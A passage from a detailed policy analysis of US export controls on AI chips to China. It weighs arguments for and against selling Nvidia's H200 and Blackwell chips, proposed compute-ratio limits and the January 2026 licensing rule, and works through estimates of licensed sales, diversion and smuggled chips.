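Huang told Patel that the controls had "accelerated their chip industry". He cited Huawei's recent record year, the stock market listings of several Chinese chip companies and Nvidia's loss of a very large share of the market. Tech Policy Press' *The China Chip Strategy That Is Backfiring on America* likewise calls Huawei the main beneficiary of the policy. ITIF's *Backfire* (2025) bases its argument on Huawei's older telecoms equipment business, which the United States had also tried to weaken. It reports that Huawei's share of that market was 34 per cent in 2024, two points higher than in 2018, and that American companies lost $33 billion of sales to Huawei between 2021 and 2024.

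These figures show that Huawei survived, but not how it would have done without the controls or whether it can make AI chips as successfully as telecoms equipment. Beijing was already trying to replace foreign technology before 2022, so it would probably have supported a Chinese rival to Nvidia anyway.

Huang thinks China already has enough compute to build dangerous models. He says its chips are slower, but it has enough electricity to make up for this by using more of them. ITIF says China has about a quarter of the world's data-centre computing capacity, compared with 44 per cent for the United States, and that China has a surplus. The Atlantic Council's figures show a much larger gap, and they are more relevant here because they measure AI computing power.

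Even if the controls eventually fail, they could slow China down for a few important years. Patel raised this point with Huang, who answered that if the next few years are critical, the world's AI models should be built on American technology then. This doesn't address Patel's worry, because a Chinese model that can break into American computer systems is just as dangerous if it runs on Nvidia chips.

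The argument about self-sufficiency also applies differently to chips and to the means of making them. Gregory Allen of CSIS, another Washington think tank, told Albergotti that Nvidia could expect to sell a lot of chips in China because Huawei's were "lousy", and that export controls were the reason. He cited the first Trump administration's decision to stop TSMC from making advanced chips for Huawei. A government could therefore sell China finished chips while denying it the factories and machines to make its own. Doing both would weaken Huawei more than chip sales alone, although China would still gain the compute.

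If China will soon make all the chips it needs, there is little point in withholding any American chip, including the newest. If the controls only speed up China's chipmaking, the United States would have to sell enough chips to meet Chinese demand before buyers there would lose interest in Huawei's. Huang admits that much of the shift to Chinese chips has already happened, though he says it can still be reversed.

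### Older chips or open sales

Few of these people favour open sales. Lutnick said the United States was offering only its "fourth best" chip. Sacks said in July 2025 that the country shouldn't sell China its best chips (Lowe, 2025, *US Shouldn't Be Selling Its Best Chips to China, Sacks Says*), and he later defended the H200 as a "lagging" chip. Kessler supported selling the H200 "under controlled conditions" (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026, *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China*). The technology analyst Ben Thompson, whom Albergotti quotes, sees the policy as a return to the old sliding scale.

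Huang's position was less clear. He told Patel that "nobody's advocating all or nothing" and that Nvidia's Rubin chips were for the United States. But The Straits Times reports that Nvidia had also asked for permission to sell its Blackwell chips to China. ITIF comes closest to supporting open sales, since it wants as few semiconductor controls as possible. Yet it too defends H200 sales partly on the grounds that Nvidia has better chips.

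None of the four arguments is a reason to hold back the newest chips. A Blackwell chip would take more business from Huawei than an H200, run CUDA just as well and earn more money. People who would sell only older chips therefore accept part of the case for withholding, which is that the best chips would help China too much. They disagree with McGuire about how much an older chip helps.

### What Beijing and Chinese companies say

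The Chinese government opposes the controls. After BIS restricted remote access to advanced chips in November 2026, the Ministry of Commerce accused Washington of abusing export controls and stretching the idea of national security, and threatened countermeasures (*China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors*, in the state-run Global Times). The Foreign Ministry called the rule "economic coercion and long-arm jurisdiction" (*Chinese FM slams new US rule curbing China's access to AI chips*, Global Times).

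Beijing also says the controls will fail. In May 2025, after Washington warned companies about using Huawei's AI chips, a ministry spokesperson said that "tripping others won't make you run faster" and predicted that such measures would weaken American industry (Global Times, *China urges US to correct Huawei chip curbs*, 2025). ITIF makes much the same prediction. Beijing's statement is weak evidence that the controls don't work, because Beijing has an interest in persuading Washington that they don't.

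Beijing wants the United States to let Chinese companies buy American chips, but it hasn't promised to allow the purchases itself. It kept hundreds of thousands of H200s waiting in Hong Kong while objecting to the American controls. Even if the United States removed every restriction, the Chinese government could still decide how many chips came in.

Chinese technology companies seem keener than their government to buy Nvidia's chips. ITIF reports strong demand for the H200, and Tom's Hardware reports that DeepSeek prefers Nvidia chips for training. Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said the new rule on remote access "sets everyone back in China", according to The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China as pressure mounts*. Tencent needs compute now and doesn't have to care who makes the chips, while the government also wants a chip industry that doesn't depend on Nvidia.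 Lau's complaint is hard to reconcile with Huang's claim that China already has plenty of compute.

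## The case for limited sales at a fixed ratio

McGuire objected to selling older chips because a buyer can make up for their lower speed by using more of them. A third group accepts this but would still let American companies sell chips to China until China's total compute reached a fixed fraction of the American total.

Four days after Trump announced the H200 sales, Phillips-Robins (2025), then a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, argued in *Don't Panic Yet Over AI Chip Sales to China* that the number of chips mattered far more than the model. He thought a couple of hundred thousand H200s would help the companies that bought them, but the United States would stay well ahead. If several million were sold, it might not. He also thought the administration could still control the number, because it had kept the licence requirement. The Commerce Department can decide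 how many chips a licence covers and when it expires, and can revoke it at any time. In a recent precedent, Trump promised Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates chip deals totalling millions of processors in May 2025, but the first approvals took six months and covered only 35,000 of Nvidia's latest chips.

### The proposed ratios

*The Right Way to Sell Chips to China* (Phillips-Robins and Tan, 2026) turns this idea into two limits. The limit on quality would let American companies sell chips about as good as the best chip China makes in large numbers. The companies could then compete with Huawei, but Chinese developers wouldn't benefit every time Nvidia improved its designs. Prototypes wouldn't count, so China couldn't raise the limit by building a few very fast chips.

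The limit on how many chips can be sold depends on total compute. Phillips-Robins and Tan estimate that the United States has 9 to 12 times as much compute as China, and would aim for a ratio of about 8 or 9 to 1. Because this is slightly below the current ratio, it leaves room for sales.

John Moolenaar, the Republican chair of the House select committee on China, had proposed a stricter version in a letter to Lutnick (House Select Committee on the CCP, 2025). He wanted to sell China only chips marginally better than its own and to cap its total compute at 10 per cent of the American total. Sales would stop whenever China exceeded that cap and could resume once it was back within the limit.

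Moolenaar's bill of April 2026, the *SCALE Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), goes further. Officials would by default refuse any licence that raised the compute of China and other "countries of concern", such as Russia and Iran, above 5 per cent of the American total. Chips that Chinese companies rent abroad would count towards this limit, which is a ratio of 20 to 1. No exported chip could perform more than 10 per cent better than the best Chinese chip produced in large enough numbers to meet a quarter of demand. If no Chinese chip met that condition, officials would refuse every application.

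In practice the bill would come close to a ban. If Phillips-Robins and Tan are right about the current ratio, China already has 8 to 11 per cent as much compute as the United States, so every new licence would exceed the 5 per cent limit. The H200 would also fail the bill's quality test, because it is about 30 per cent faster than Huawei's 910C. The benchmark for that test could be lower than the 910C, since the bill ignores Chinese designs manufactured abroad and many 910Cs contain dies from TSMC. PolicySoup's *H.R. 8306 (119th) Bill Overview* lists the bill as still in committee.

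If American compute triples every year, the formula for lag puts China about 23 months behind in compute at a ratio of 8 to 1, about 25 months at 10 to 1 and about 33 months at 20 to 1. Moolenaar's original target and the lower one from Phillips-Robins and Tan are therefore only about two months apart.

### The January 2026 rule

The closest the United States has come to enacting a ratio is the rule that the Bureau of Industry and Security issued in January 2026. Besides staying below 21,000 TPP, a chip must have memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second and must already have been on sale in the United States. To get a case-by-case review, the exporter has to certify several things:

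- Its total exports of the chip to China and Macau, measured in TPP, will be no more than half of what it has shipped for use in the United States since the chip's launch.
- The exports won't delay any American customer's order for its advanced chips, or use factory capacity that would otherwise make similar or better chips for American customers.
- An independent laboratory with headquarters in the United States will test each shipment there, usually by sampling, to confirm the chips' specifications.
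- The chips aren't for military use, and the buyer will screen anyone who rents computing power on them.

The rule keeps the presumption of refusal for Chinese companies' data centres outside China. It also applies only to exports from the United States, so H200s, which TSMC makes in Taiwan, have to enter the United States before they go to China. The government collects its 25 per cent when they enter, through a tariff on certain advanced chips imported for use elsewhere (White & Case, *President Trump orders narrowly targeted 25% Section 232 tariff*). Importers can't reclaim the money when the chips leave (EY, *US Section 232 proclamation imposes 25% tariff on certain semiconductors*, 2026). CNAS's *Unpacking the H200 Export Policy* (2026) concludes that the tariff works as an export fee.

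The 50 per cent cap limits H200 sales in China to half of H200 sales in the United States. It doesn't control the ratio between the two countries' total compute, because it leaves out Huawei's chips, smuggled chips and all the Blackwell chips that American companies have bought. Estimates of how many chips it would allow range from about 890,000, in the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy's *Assessing Outcomes of H200 Exports to China*, to the two million that Phillips-Robins and Tan thought possible. By the lower estimate, the nearly 880,000 chips that the Commerce Department had approved by May used up almost the whole cap.

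The other conditions are harder to check than the cap. IAPS's *New BIS Licensing Policy for H200s* describes the rule in its title as "Tough Guidelines, Weak Enforcement", and the Council on Foreign Relations calls it unenforceable. An American laboratory can confirm that a chip is an H200 but not who will be using it in Shanghai a year later. The promise about American supply is also hard to verify, because it depends on what factories would have made without the sales to China. In a letter about the rule, the House Select Committee on China (2026) pointed out that the three leading memory makers expected shortages to last through 2026.

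### Two years under a ratio rule

To apply a true ratio rule, officials would have to work out each year how many chips to license:

X = U / R − C − D

X is the compute the United States can license for sale. U is the compute the United States will have at the end of the year, R is the target ratio, C is the compute China has at the start of the year, and D is the compute China will add without licensed sales, by making, smuggling or renting chips.

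Suppose the United States starts with compute equal to 10 million H200s and doubles it every year. China starts with 1 million and, without licensed sales, would add 600,000 in the first year and 1.2 million in the second. If no chips wear out, the rule works like this:

| | Target of 10 to 1 | Target of 8 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| China's limit at the end of year 1 | 2 million | 2.5 million |
| Licensed sales in year 1 | 400,000 | 900,000 |
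| China's limit at the end of year 2 | 4 million | 5 million |
| Licensed sales in year 2 | 800,000 | 1.3 million |

Under the 10 to 1 target, China's compute quadruples in two years while the ratio stays the same. The difference in compute between the two countries also grows, from 9 million H200s to 36 million.

The formula is most sensitive to the estimate of Chinese compute, which is the number American officials know least about. At a ratio of 10 to 1, underestimating Chinese compute by a million H200s would lead officials to license a million too many, while overestimating American compute by the same amount would lead them to license 100,000 too many.

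### What a wrong estimate does

Phillips-Robins and Tan list what analysts would have to estimate: the chips China already has, the capacity of its factories, legal imports, smuggling, and how long chips last. Even Huawei's output is disputed. The research firm SemiAnalysis put it at about 800,000 Ascend chips in 2025, four times the 200,000 that Kessler had given Congress as the maximum. Part of the difference may be that the lower figure leaves out chips with foreign dies, since Moolenaar's letter describes it as what Huawei could make domestically. A ratio rule would have to count those chips as well.

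In the example above, suppose officials aim for a ratio of 10 to 1 and expect Huawei to make 200,000 Ascend 910Cs in the first year, equal to about 160,000 H200s by TPP. If Huawei makes 800,000, China adds 480,000 H200s' worth of compute more than officials expected. Officials license 400,000 H200s when they should have licensed none, and the ratio falls to about 8 to 1. If they expect 800,000 910Cs and Huawei makes only 200,000, they license no H200s, the ratio rises to 12.5 to 1, and Nvidia loses 400,000 sales that the rule would have allowed.

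A dispute over one company's output could therefore change the result as much as choosing a target of 8 to 1 instead of 10 to 1. The real American total is probably larger than in the example, so the same error would change the real ratio less. But analysts also disagree about China's existing stock of chips. The Atlantic Council's figures for mid-2025 imply a ratio of about 5 to 1. At that ratio, even an 8 to 1 target would probably have allowed no sales.

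The estimates for 2026 differ at least as much. The Hudson Institute, another Washington think tank, cites an Institute for Progress estimate that Huawei will make the equivalent of 62,000 to 160,000 B300s, or about 220,000 to 560,000 H200s by TPP. Epoch AI's estimate is 880,000 H100s, which have the same TPP as H200s.

Moolenaar would have the government produce an official estimate every year. Phillips-Robins and Tan doubt that American intelligence agencies are suited to this kind of commercial research, and warn that an error in a yearly estimate would affect a whole year of orders. Issuing smaller licences throughout the year would reduce the damage, because officials could stop issuing them when new information arrived. The November 2026 rule on remote access could also help officials count rented chips. According to The National Law Review, BIS expects exporters to keep records of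 whether a foreign data centre's customers are Chinese-owned.

Better data would still leave some uncertainty, so officials would have to decide which mistake would be worse. Phillips-Robins and Tan say the government should choose a higher ratio as a safety margin if selling too many chips is the greater danger, and a lower one if lost sales matter more.

### Objections from both sides

People who want to withhold chips object that a limit tied to American compute rises as American compute grows. If the danger from China depends on how many AI agents or weapons projects it can run, a constant ratio doesn't contain that danger. Phillips-Robins and Tan would tighten the rules over time, especially if the government considers selling more powerful chips. They also take the administration's commitment to exports as given, so they compare a ratio with looser sales, not with a ban. That assumption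 was reasonable in April 2026, but it is weaker now that Nvidia has stopped shipping H200s and Congress is considering a ban on advanced chips.

The January cap is half of American buyers' H200 purchases, and it is now nearly fixed because those buyers have largely moved on to newer chips. But if Trump allows Blackwell sales on the same terms in two or three years, the cap will be half of a much larger number.

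Mistaken approvals also have lasting effects, because officials can revoke a licence but can't take back the chips. Phillips-Robins and Tan note that DeepSeek probably trained its 2025 models partly on Nvidia chips imported before the 2023 controls. But the effect of a mistake shrinks as both countries add more chips. In the example, the 400,000 H200s that officials license by mistake lower the ratio from 9.6 to 8.1 in the first year. If both countries' additions double in the second year and officials license no more chips, the ratio is 8.6, compared with 9.4 without the mistake. A mistake therefore does the most harm if the next year or two are decisive, as Amodei believes.

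Another objection applies to sales of any size. Phillips-Robins warns that Japan, the Netherlands and Taiwan may ask why they should bear the cost of their own restrictions on China if the United States is selling it advanced chips.

The main problem for chip companies is planning. Nvidia has to order factory capacity and memory long before it knows next year's limit, and a Chinese company has little reason to build its data centres around CUDA if it may not be able to buy more chips. Moolenaar replies in the House Select Committee on China's *Moolenaar Introduces SCALE Act To Create Objective Chip Export Standards* (2026) that regular assessments and measurable thresholds would make the system predictable. His bill would also stop officials from lowering the performance limit unless they told Congress in writing of a specific threat. It gives no such protection against a change in the 5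 per cent calculation, and such a change could end sales altogether. Still, a published formula might be easier to plan around than the reversals over the H20 in 2025.

Chip companies also dislike having to put American customers first. The Semiconductor Industry Association (2025) said the requirements of the Gain AI Act would be "impossible to comply with as a practical matter". Nvidia later sold H200s under a rule with a similar condition, so exporters can sign such a promise, though the sales are not evidence that anyone checked whether Nvidia kept it.

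A ratio rule also conflicts with the plan to take business from Huawei. Each extra chip Huawei makes counts toward China's limit, so American companies would have to sell less as Huawei expanded, when Lutnick and Sacks would want them to sell more. Phillips-Robins and Tan aim only to keep some Chinese developers on American chips without giving up most of the American lead in compute.

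## How sales change the balance of computing power

A chip sold to China adds to Chinese compute. The sale may also replace one by Huawei, help pay for American research, or delay an American customer's order. Whether the ratio of American to Chinese compute falls or rises depends on the size of these effects.

### The break-even point

Suppose the United States has r times as much compute as China and sells it one chip. The displacement, q, is the Chinese compute that never gets made because of the sale, measured in chips of the kind sold. China's total therefore rises by 1 − q. The net American gain, g, is the compute that the extra revenue pays for, minus the diversion from US buyers. The ratio widens only if American compute grows by a larger percentage than Chinese compute, which means:

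g > r × (1 − q)

Suppose the United States has 10 million chips and China has 1 million, so that r is 10. If American companies sell China 100,000 chips and q is 0.9, China's total rises by only 10,000 chips, or 1 per cent. For r to rise, American compute must grow by more than 1 per cent, or 100,000 chips, so each chip sold must add more than one chip to the American total. If q is 0, each chip sold must add more than ten.

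| Ratio before the sale | Gain needed per chip if q = 0 | If q = 0.5 | If q = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 2.5 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 10 | 5 | 1 |
| 30 | 30 | 15 | 3 |

The further ahead the United States is, the harder the test is to pass, because the same chip is a larger share of a smaller Chinese total. The test is much easier to pass if the measure is the absolute difference in compute, which widens whenever g is greater than 1 − q, whatever the ratio. For example, if r is 10, q is 0.9 and g is 0.5, a sale increases the difference but lowers the ratio.

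If q is exactly 1, any American gain widens the ratio. If q is above 1, the ratio can widen even with a small American loss. But q is hard to measure, because it depends on what Chinese factories would have made without the sale.

### Blackwell-class chips

The closest thing to a forecast of open sales is the Institute for Progress (IFP) paper *Should the US Sell Blackwell Chips to China?* (Adamson, Khan and colleagues, 2025). It modelled sales of the B30A, a chip that Nvidia was reportedly planning for China. The B30A would have had half the performance of the B300 at about half the price. A Chinese developer could have matched an American cluster by buying twice as many chips, at an extra cost of about 20 per cent. Trump refused to allow the sales.

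The model covers only compute made in 2026, counted in B300 equivalents. American companies make 6.89 million and Chinese companies make 167,000. The Chinese figure is the average of two forecasts for Huawei, plus another 50% for other Chinese chip designers. Customers in the United States get three quarters of the American chips that China doesn't buy, and other countries get the rest. Without sales to China or smuggling, the United States gets 31 times as much new compute as China.

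| Case | What China obtains | US advantage if supply can grow | US advantage if supply is fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No sales or smuggling | No American chips | 31 | 31 |
| Smuggling only | 4% of planned American output | 11.7 | 11.2 |
| Conservative sales | 26% of Nvidia's planned output | 4.0 | 3.3 |
| Baseline sales | 45% of Nvidia's planned output | 2.4 | 1.7 |
| Aggressive sales | Up to 45% of all American makers' sales | 1.6 | China ahead by 1.1 |

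If chip supply can grow, factories can make extra chips for China without taking any from other customers, but if supply is fixed, every chip China buys is one that another customer doesn't get. The 26 per cent figure is the share of Nvidia's revenue that came from China before the 2022 controls. Adamson and colleagues based the 45 per cent figure on makers of chipmaking equipment, several of which earned well over 40 per cent of their revenue in China in 2024, when Chinese companies were stockpiling. The aggressive case assumes that even Google and Amazon sell chips to China, though they normally only rent theirs out. The Chinese lead in that case is better read as an upper limit than as a prediction.

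In the conservative case, China would spend around $51 billion on B30As in one year, at the reported price of about $22,500 per chip. Alibaba, one of the richest buyers, plans to invest a little more than that in all its AI work over three years. Chinese companies together might find the money, particularly with subsidies, but a case that assumes this much spending is not very conservative.

The model holds Chinese output at 167,000 in every case, so q is zero. Adamson and colleagues defend this assumption by saying that Huawei can't make enough chips to meet demand and that Beijing will guarantee it customers anyway. The assumption has a limited effect over a single year. In the conservative case, China buys about 1.1 million B300 equivalents, nearly seven times what it makes. If those imports closed every AI chip line in China, q would still be only about 0.15, and the American advantage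 would be 4.6 instead of 4.0. Displacement could matter more over several years if lost income kept Huawei from building new capacity, but a one-year model can't show that.

The production figures are from October 2025 and now look low. Epoch AI's estimates for 2026 are 23 million H100 equivalents for Nvidia and 880,000 for Huawei. Using these estimates in the same model, with its other assumptions unchanged, lowers the advantage without sales from 31 to about 21. In the conservative case, the advantage falls only from 4.0 to about 3.8, because imports on that scale far exceed China's own production.

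### Unrestricted H200 sales

IFP's *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025), published just before Trump announced the H200 sales, repeated the exercise for the older chip. It kept the earlier scenarios but changed three assumptions. Chinese buyers are assumed to spend the same amount but get less compute, because a dollar spent on an H200 training cluster buys about 70 per cent as much as a dollar spent on a B300 cluster. Chinese subsidies are assumed to be no more than $15 billion. Some smuggling of Blackwell chips is assumed to continue, since buyers would still want them.

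The results also depend on number format, which is how many bits a chip uses for each number in a calculation. Blackwell chips can use 8-bit numbers (FP8) or 4-bit numbers (FP4), and a B300 is three times as fast at FP4 as at FP8. The H200 and Huawei's 910C can't calculate below 8 bits. If American developers learn to use FP4 for most of their work, they will gain much more speed, which China can get only from smuggled Blackwells.

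| 2026 compute, US advantage over China | FP8 | FP4 |
|---|---|---|
| No sales or smuggling | 21 | 49 |
| Unrestricted H200 sales | 4.0 to 1.3 | 6.7 to 2.1 |

The body of IFP's report labels both of the lower ranges FP4. This must be a mistake, because the report's own inputs give roughly 4.0 for conservative sales at FP8 and 6.7 at FP4. The summary combines the two ranges into one, from 6.7 to 1.2, although the lowest figure in the body is 1.3. This small difference doesn't affect the argument.

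For training, the FP8 column is probably more accurate in 2026. Industry experts told IFP in late 2025 that no company was yet using pure FP4 arithmetic to train models, and Epoch AI found that earlier formats took three to four years to spread. Developers use FP4 more when they run finished models, but an H200 still gets part of the benefit there. It can save memory bandwidth by storing a model's numbers in 4 bits, then do the arithmetic in 8 bits.

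The same issue affects TPP, the measure in the export rules. A B300's TPP is high because of its speed at FP4. By TPP, a B300 equals about 3.8 H200s on Adamson and colleagues' figures, or 3.5 on Del Sozzo and colleagues', but at FP8 it equals only about 2.5. TPP therefore understates how much a large order of H200s adds to China's training capacity.

### From one year's chips to the installed total

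Both models compare only new chips. Estimates of installed compute are older or rougher. Adamson and colleagues cite a fivefold American lead in AI supercomputers in 2025, close to the Atlantic Council's figure of 5.3 for mid-2025. In April 2026, Phillips-Robins and Tan estimated that the United States had 9 to 12 times as much total compute as China. Different counting methods may explain much of the difference, but the American lead could also have grown quickly, since the United States was adding new chips at much more than five times China's rate.

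One year of large sales could reduce the ratio of American to Chinese installed computing power to less than half of what it would be without them. Suppose the United States began 2026 with five times China's computing power and its total grew 2.3-fold during the year, the growth that Adamson and colleagues assume for Nvidia chips. Without sales, using their ratio of 31 to 1 for new chips, the installed ratio would rise from 5 to about 9.5 by December. With a conservative estimate of B30A sales, it would fall to about 4.4. If the ratio started at 10 instead, it would rise to about 16 without sales and fall to about 5.4 with them.

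### Chips diverted from American buyers

So far g has been zero, or slightly negative where supply is fixed. *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026), from the think tank IFP, tries to measure the diversion directly. It estimates that making 100,000 H200s for China could delay about 75,000 B200s, which are Blackwell chips slightly less powerful than the B300.

This calculation is based on the supply of high-bandwidth memory (HBM). An H200 needs six stacks of HBM and a B200 needs eight of the same kind, so the stacks in one H200 would supply three quarters of a B200. At FP8 precision, a B200 does about 4,500 trillion operations a second and an H200 about 1,980 trillion. For each H200 made for China, American buyers therefore lose about 3,375 trillion operations a second (0.75 × 4,500 trillion), which is about 1.7 times what China gains.

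In the break-even formula, g would then be −1.7. For the ratio to stay at 10, every H200 sold would have to prevent about 1.17 H200s' worth of Chinese chips.

This is the maximum loss, as IFP acknowledges. The loss would be this large only if memory makers couldn't produce any more of this kind of HBM, Nvidia would otherwise have put all of it into B200s, and all those B200s would have gone to American customers. The last condition is too strong, because only about 75 per cent of the world's AI compute is in the United States. If a quarter of the lost B200s would have gone elsewhere, the American loss falls from 1.7 to about 1.3 times the Chinese gain.

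Good evidence indicates that supply was tight. All three big HBM makers said they had sold their output for 2026. TSMC's chief executive said demand for its 3-nanometre production, which the newest AI chips use, was three times capacity. Nvidia faced the trade-off directly when it made about 250,000 new H200s for China in early 2026. It reportedly moved the capacity to its Rubin chips in March while Beijing delayed approving imports. By IFP's ratio, the capacity used for those H200s could have made up to 187,500 B200s. If the H200s then sat in a warehouse, making them reduced the compute available to American customers without adding to China's.

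The shortage continued later in the year. Nvidia warned in August about a lack of memory components (Global News' *Nvidia data centre revenue more than doubled to $89B* (2026)). By late October it had committed $390 billion to future supplies and capacity, up from $279 billion three months earlier, mainly because of multiyear memory contracts (Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (2026)).

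Exactly how many H200s trade off against each B200 will matter less as American buyers move to Rubin, which uses a newer type of HBM. An HBM stack made for an H200 doesn't fit a Rubin chip. But the two still compete for some of the same factory equipment, so H200 orders could slow Rubin production if they continued long enough for factories to adjust their plans.

IFP found much weaker evidence of diversion for chips already in stock. Nvidia reportedly had 700,000 unsold H200s in late 2025. Recorded sales of H100s and H200s had fallen from 791,000 in the third quarter of 2024 to 23,000 in the last quarter of 2025, which suggests that few buyers wanted them at the going price. Chinese customers were reportedly paying about $27,000 per chip. American sellers asked $30,000 to $34,000 online, but some large customers could pay less than $20,000. A sale from stock diverts a chip only if an American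 customer would have bought it at the Chinese price, and only Nvidia and its customers know whether any would have.

Since then demand for older chips has strengthened. Colette Kress, Nvidia's interim chief executive, said in November that customers renewing multiyear rentals of Hopper chips were agreeing to pay up to twice the original rate, according to Observer's *Even Nvidia’s Rivals Are Buying Jensen Huang’s Rubin Chips* (2026). A company that rents an installed chip may not be willing to buy a new one and find power for it, but it is probably harder to call an H200 in a warehouse surplus than it was in March. Even if no American wants the chip, so that g is about zero, selling it still lowers the ratio unless q is at least 1.

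### What the cap would allow

The January 2026 rule limits total exports of a chip to half of what its maker has shipped for use in the United States. Estimates of that limit differ because Nvidia doesn't publish its H200 sales by country.

IFP starts with Epoch AI's estimate that Nvidia had sold 4.3 million H100s and H200s worldwide by the end of 2025. It assumes that about half were H200s and that 75 per cent of those went to the United States. Half of that American total is about 787,000 chips, and AMD's MI325X adds only about 30,000. Sales or the American share may have been higher, so IFP puts the upper limit for both chips at about a million.

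The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy's figure of about 890,000 is within that range. Raising the American share of H200 sales from 75 to 85 per cent would account for the difference. The two million that Phillips-Robins and Tan thought possible is harder to reach, because it would require four million H200s in the United States, nearly as many as all the H100s and H200s that Nvidia had sold worldwide. Chinese companies had reportedly ordered two million H200s by January, but orders don't raise the cap.

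IFP says a million H200s would provide about four times as much computing power as all the chips China could make in 2026, which implies Chinese output worth only 250,000 H200s. If Epoch AI is right that Huawei alone will make the equivalent of 880,000, a million H200s would add roughly as much compute as Huawei does. The cap allows a large addition to Chinese compute on either estimate, but whether it would roughly double the supply from Chinese chipmakers or increase it much more depends on how much Huawei produces.

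### Licences and deliveries in 2026

China received far fewer chips than companies requested. BIS approved just over 879,000 of the 3.4 million chips requested between December 2025 and May 2026, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026). EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026) reports that the committee's records mark the approvals "Approved, not shipped". In July, Kessler told Congress that the quantity shipped so far was "trivial" (Quaggin, *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*, 2026).

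Nvidia's licensed Hopper sales to China then rose to $2.4 billion in the quarter to October, which would pay for about 89,000 H200s at $27,000 each. Nvidia didn't say how much of that came from H200s, according to Financial Express. In the previous quarter, China accounted for less than 1 per cent of data-centre revenue, according to Business Today's *Trump admin cleared 272,000 AI chips for Chinese tech giants* (2026), which would pay for at most another 33,000 chips. So by late October Nvidia had probably sold China at most about 120,000 H200s, around 14 per cent of the number approved. The 600,000 waiting in Hong Kong would be worth about $16 billion at the same price, so Nvidia can't have counted most of them as sales.

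The table below uses IFP's FP8 estimate for 2026 to show roughly what these volumes would mean. It assumes no smuggling, displacement or diversion.

| H200s reaching China in 2026 | US advantage in compute added that year |
|---|---|
| None | 21 |
| 120,000 (probable upper limit of sales to October) | 17 |
| 879,000 (everything BIS approved) | 9 |
| 3.4 million (everything companies requested) | 3 |

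Actual sales had a small effect on the US advantage in computing power, while the approved chips could more than halve it. Most of that difference is due to Beijing keeping the chips out. IFP had expected Chinese companies to buy large volumes, because China had no rival to the H200 and had not restricted it.

IFP's estimates were closer to what the companies wanted. Its conservative H200 case implies purchases of roughly 2 million chips and its baseline case about 3.5 million, near the numbers that companies ordered and requested. But requests may overstate demand, because buyers who expect officials to cut their requests have a reason to ask for more than they need. Business Today reports that Alibaba sought about 950,000 chips and BIS approved 75,000. At $27,000 each, the full request would have cost nearly $26 billion, about half of Alibaba's planned AI investment for three years.

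### What the revenue pays for

A sale that diverts chips can still help the United States if the money from it adds more American compute than the diversion removes. Nvidia's accounts give a generous upper limit on that benefit. The company's gross margin was 74.8 per cent in the quarter to October, so its products cost about a quarter of its revenue to make. If H200s earned the same margin and Nvidia spent all the profit on making more chips for Americans at cost, each sale would pay for about three extra chips, or two if the government took its 25 per cent. With a ratio of 10, three extra chips would widen the ratio only if q were above 0.7, and two only if q were above 0.8.

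Nvidia doesn't spend its profits that way, and in 2026 it couldn't have, because factories and memory makers had no spare capacity. It also isn't short of money. In the quarter to October, Nvidia returned $28.1 billion to shareholders through dividends and share buybacks, nearly twelve times its licensed sales to China. An extra billion dollars from Chinese customers would probably have gone to shareholders too.

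The calculation could in principle understate the value of research, because one better design improves every chip that Nvidia makes afterwards. Open sales would also earn Nvidia far more than licensed sales. If China bought 26 per cent of the $107.6 billion of products that Nvidia now sells to data centres each quarter, it would spend about $28 billion a quarter, though Nvidia might otherwise have sold the same chips to someone else.

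Kress's remarks in November suggest that it could have. The investment bank Jefferies had forecast that the new rule on remote access might reduce Nvidia's data-centre revenue by $44 billion to $62 billion next year. Kress said the rule would not affect total revenue, because Nvidia had a backlog of orders for advanced chips such as Rubin, according to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026). She had a reason to reassure investors, and a backlog can shrink. Still, Nvidia's forecast for the next quarter fits what she said. Mint's *Nvidia Q3 results FY27* (2026) reports that the company expected revenue of about $130 billion, up 12 per cent from the previous quarter, without any data-centre compute sales to China. Part of the increase is because the forecast quarter is a week longer than usual.

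If Kress is right, selling Rubin chips to China would bring Nvidia no extra revenue while the backlog lasts. Each chip would be taken from another customer's order, and about three quarters of those customers' chips would have gone to the United States, so g is about −0.75. With a ratio of 10, each sale would narrow the gap unless it prevented Chinese companies from making at least 1.075 Rubin chips' worth of compute. Once supply caught up with demand, sales to China would bring in extra revenue and no longer divert chips from other customers, but the same test would still apply to each sale.

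## Smuggled chips and chips rented abroad

Chinese developers already use American chips that smugglers bring into China and chips that they rent in other countries. How much open sales would add to China's compute depends on how much developers would get from these sources anyway. If a company buys a chip legally instead of from a smuggler, China's total doesn't change, and Nvidia gains little because it also earns money on the chips that smugglers divert.

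Smuggled and rented chips make it harder to tell how well the controls have worked. If a Chinese developer made a good model without any American chips, that would be strong evidence that the chips don't matter much, but the evidence is much weaker if the developer had thousands of them.

### How many chips smugglers bring in

The most detailed public estimate, in Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), puts the total smuggled into China by the end of 2025 at about 660,000 H100 equivalents, or roughly a third of China's compute. The 90 per cent range is 290,000 to 1.6 million.

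Epoch AI estimated the total in two ways and averaged the results. One estimate is based on chips leaving the legal supply chain. Prosecutors and journalists have alleged that about 157,000 chips, equivalent to 282,000 H100s, were diverted or went missing. Epoch AI lowered this number to account for false allegations and chips that never reached China, then raised it to account for undetected smuggling. It guesses that about a quarter of smuggling is detected, though the share could be anywhere from 10 to 80 per cent. The median estimate is about 530,000.

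The other estimate starts with sellers inside China, where trading in these chips is legal. Epoch AI assumes that 38 to 150 sellers were active in 2024 and that each sold between about 200 and 12,000 chips a year. It then adds chips bought without a middleman, which gives a median estimate of about 700,000 chips.

The two medians are close, but the ranges are so wide that this agreement gives only slightly more confidence in either. Earlier estimates aren't much of a check either, because they aren't fully independent. Epoch AI took its method for counting sellers from CNAS (2025), which estimated that smugglers brought about 140,000 chips into China in 2024. ChinaTalk's estimate of 452,000 H100 equivalents by the end of 2025 also builds on the CNAS figure.

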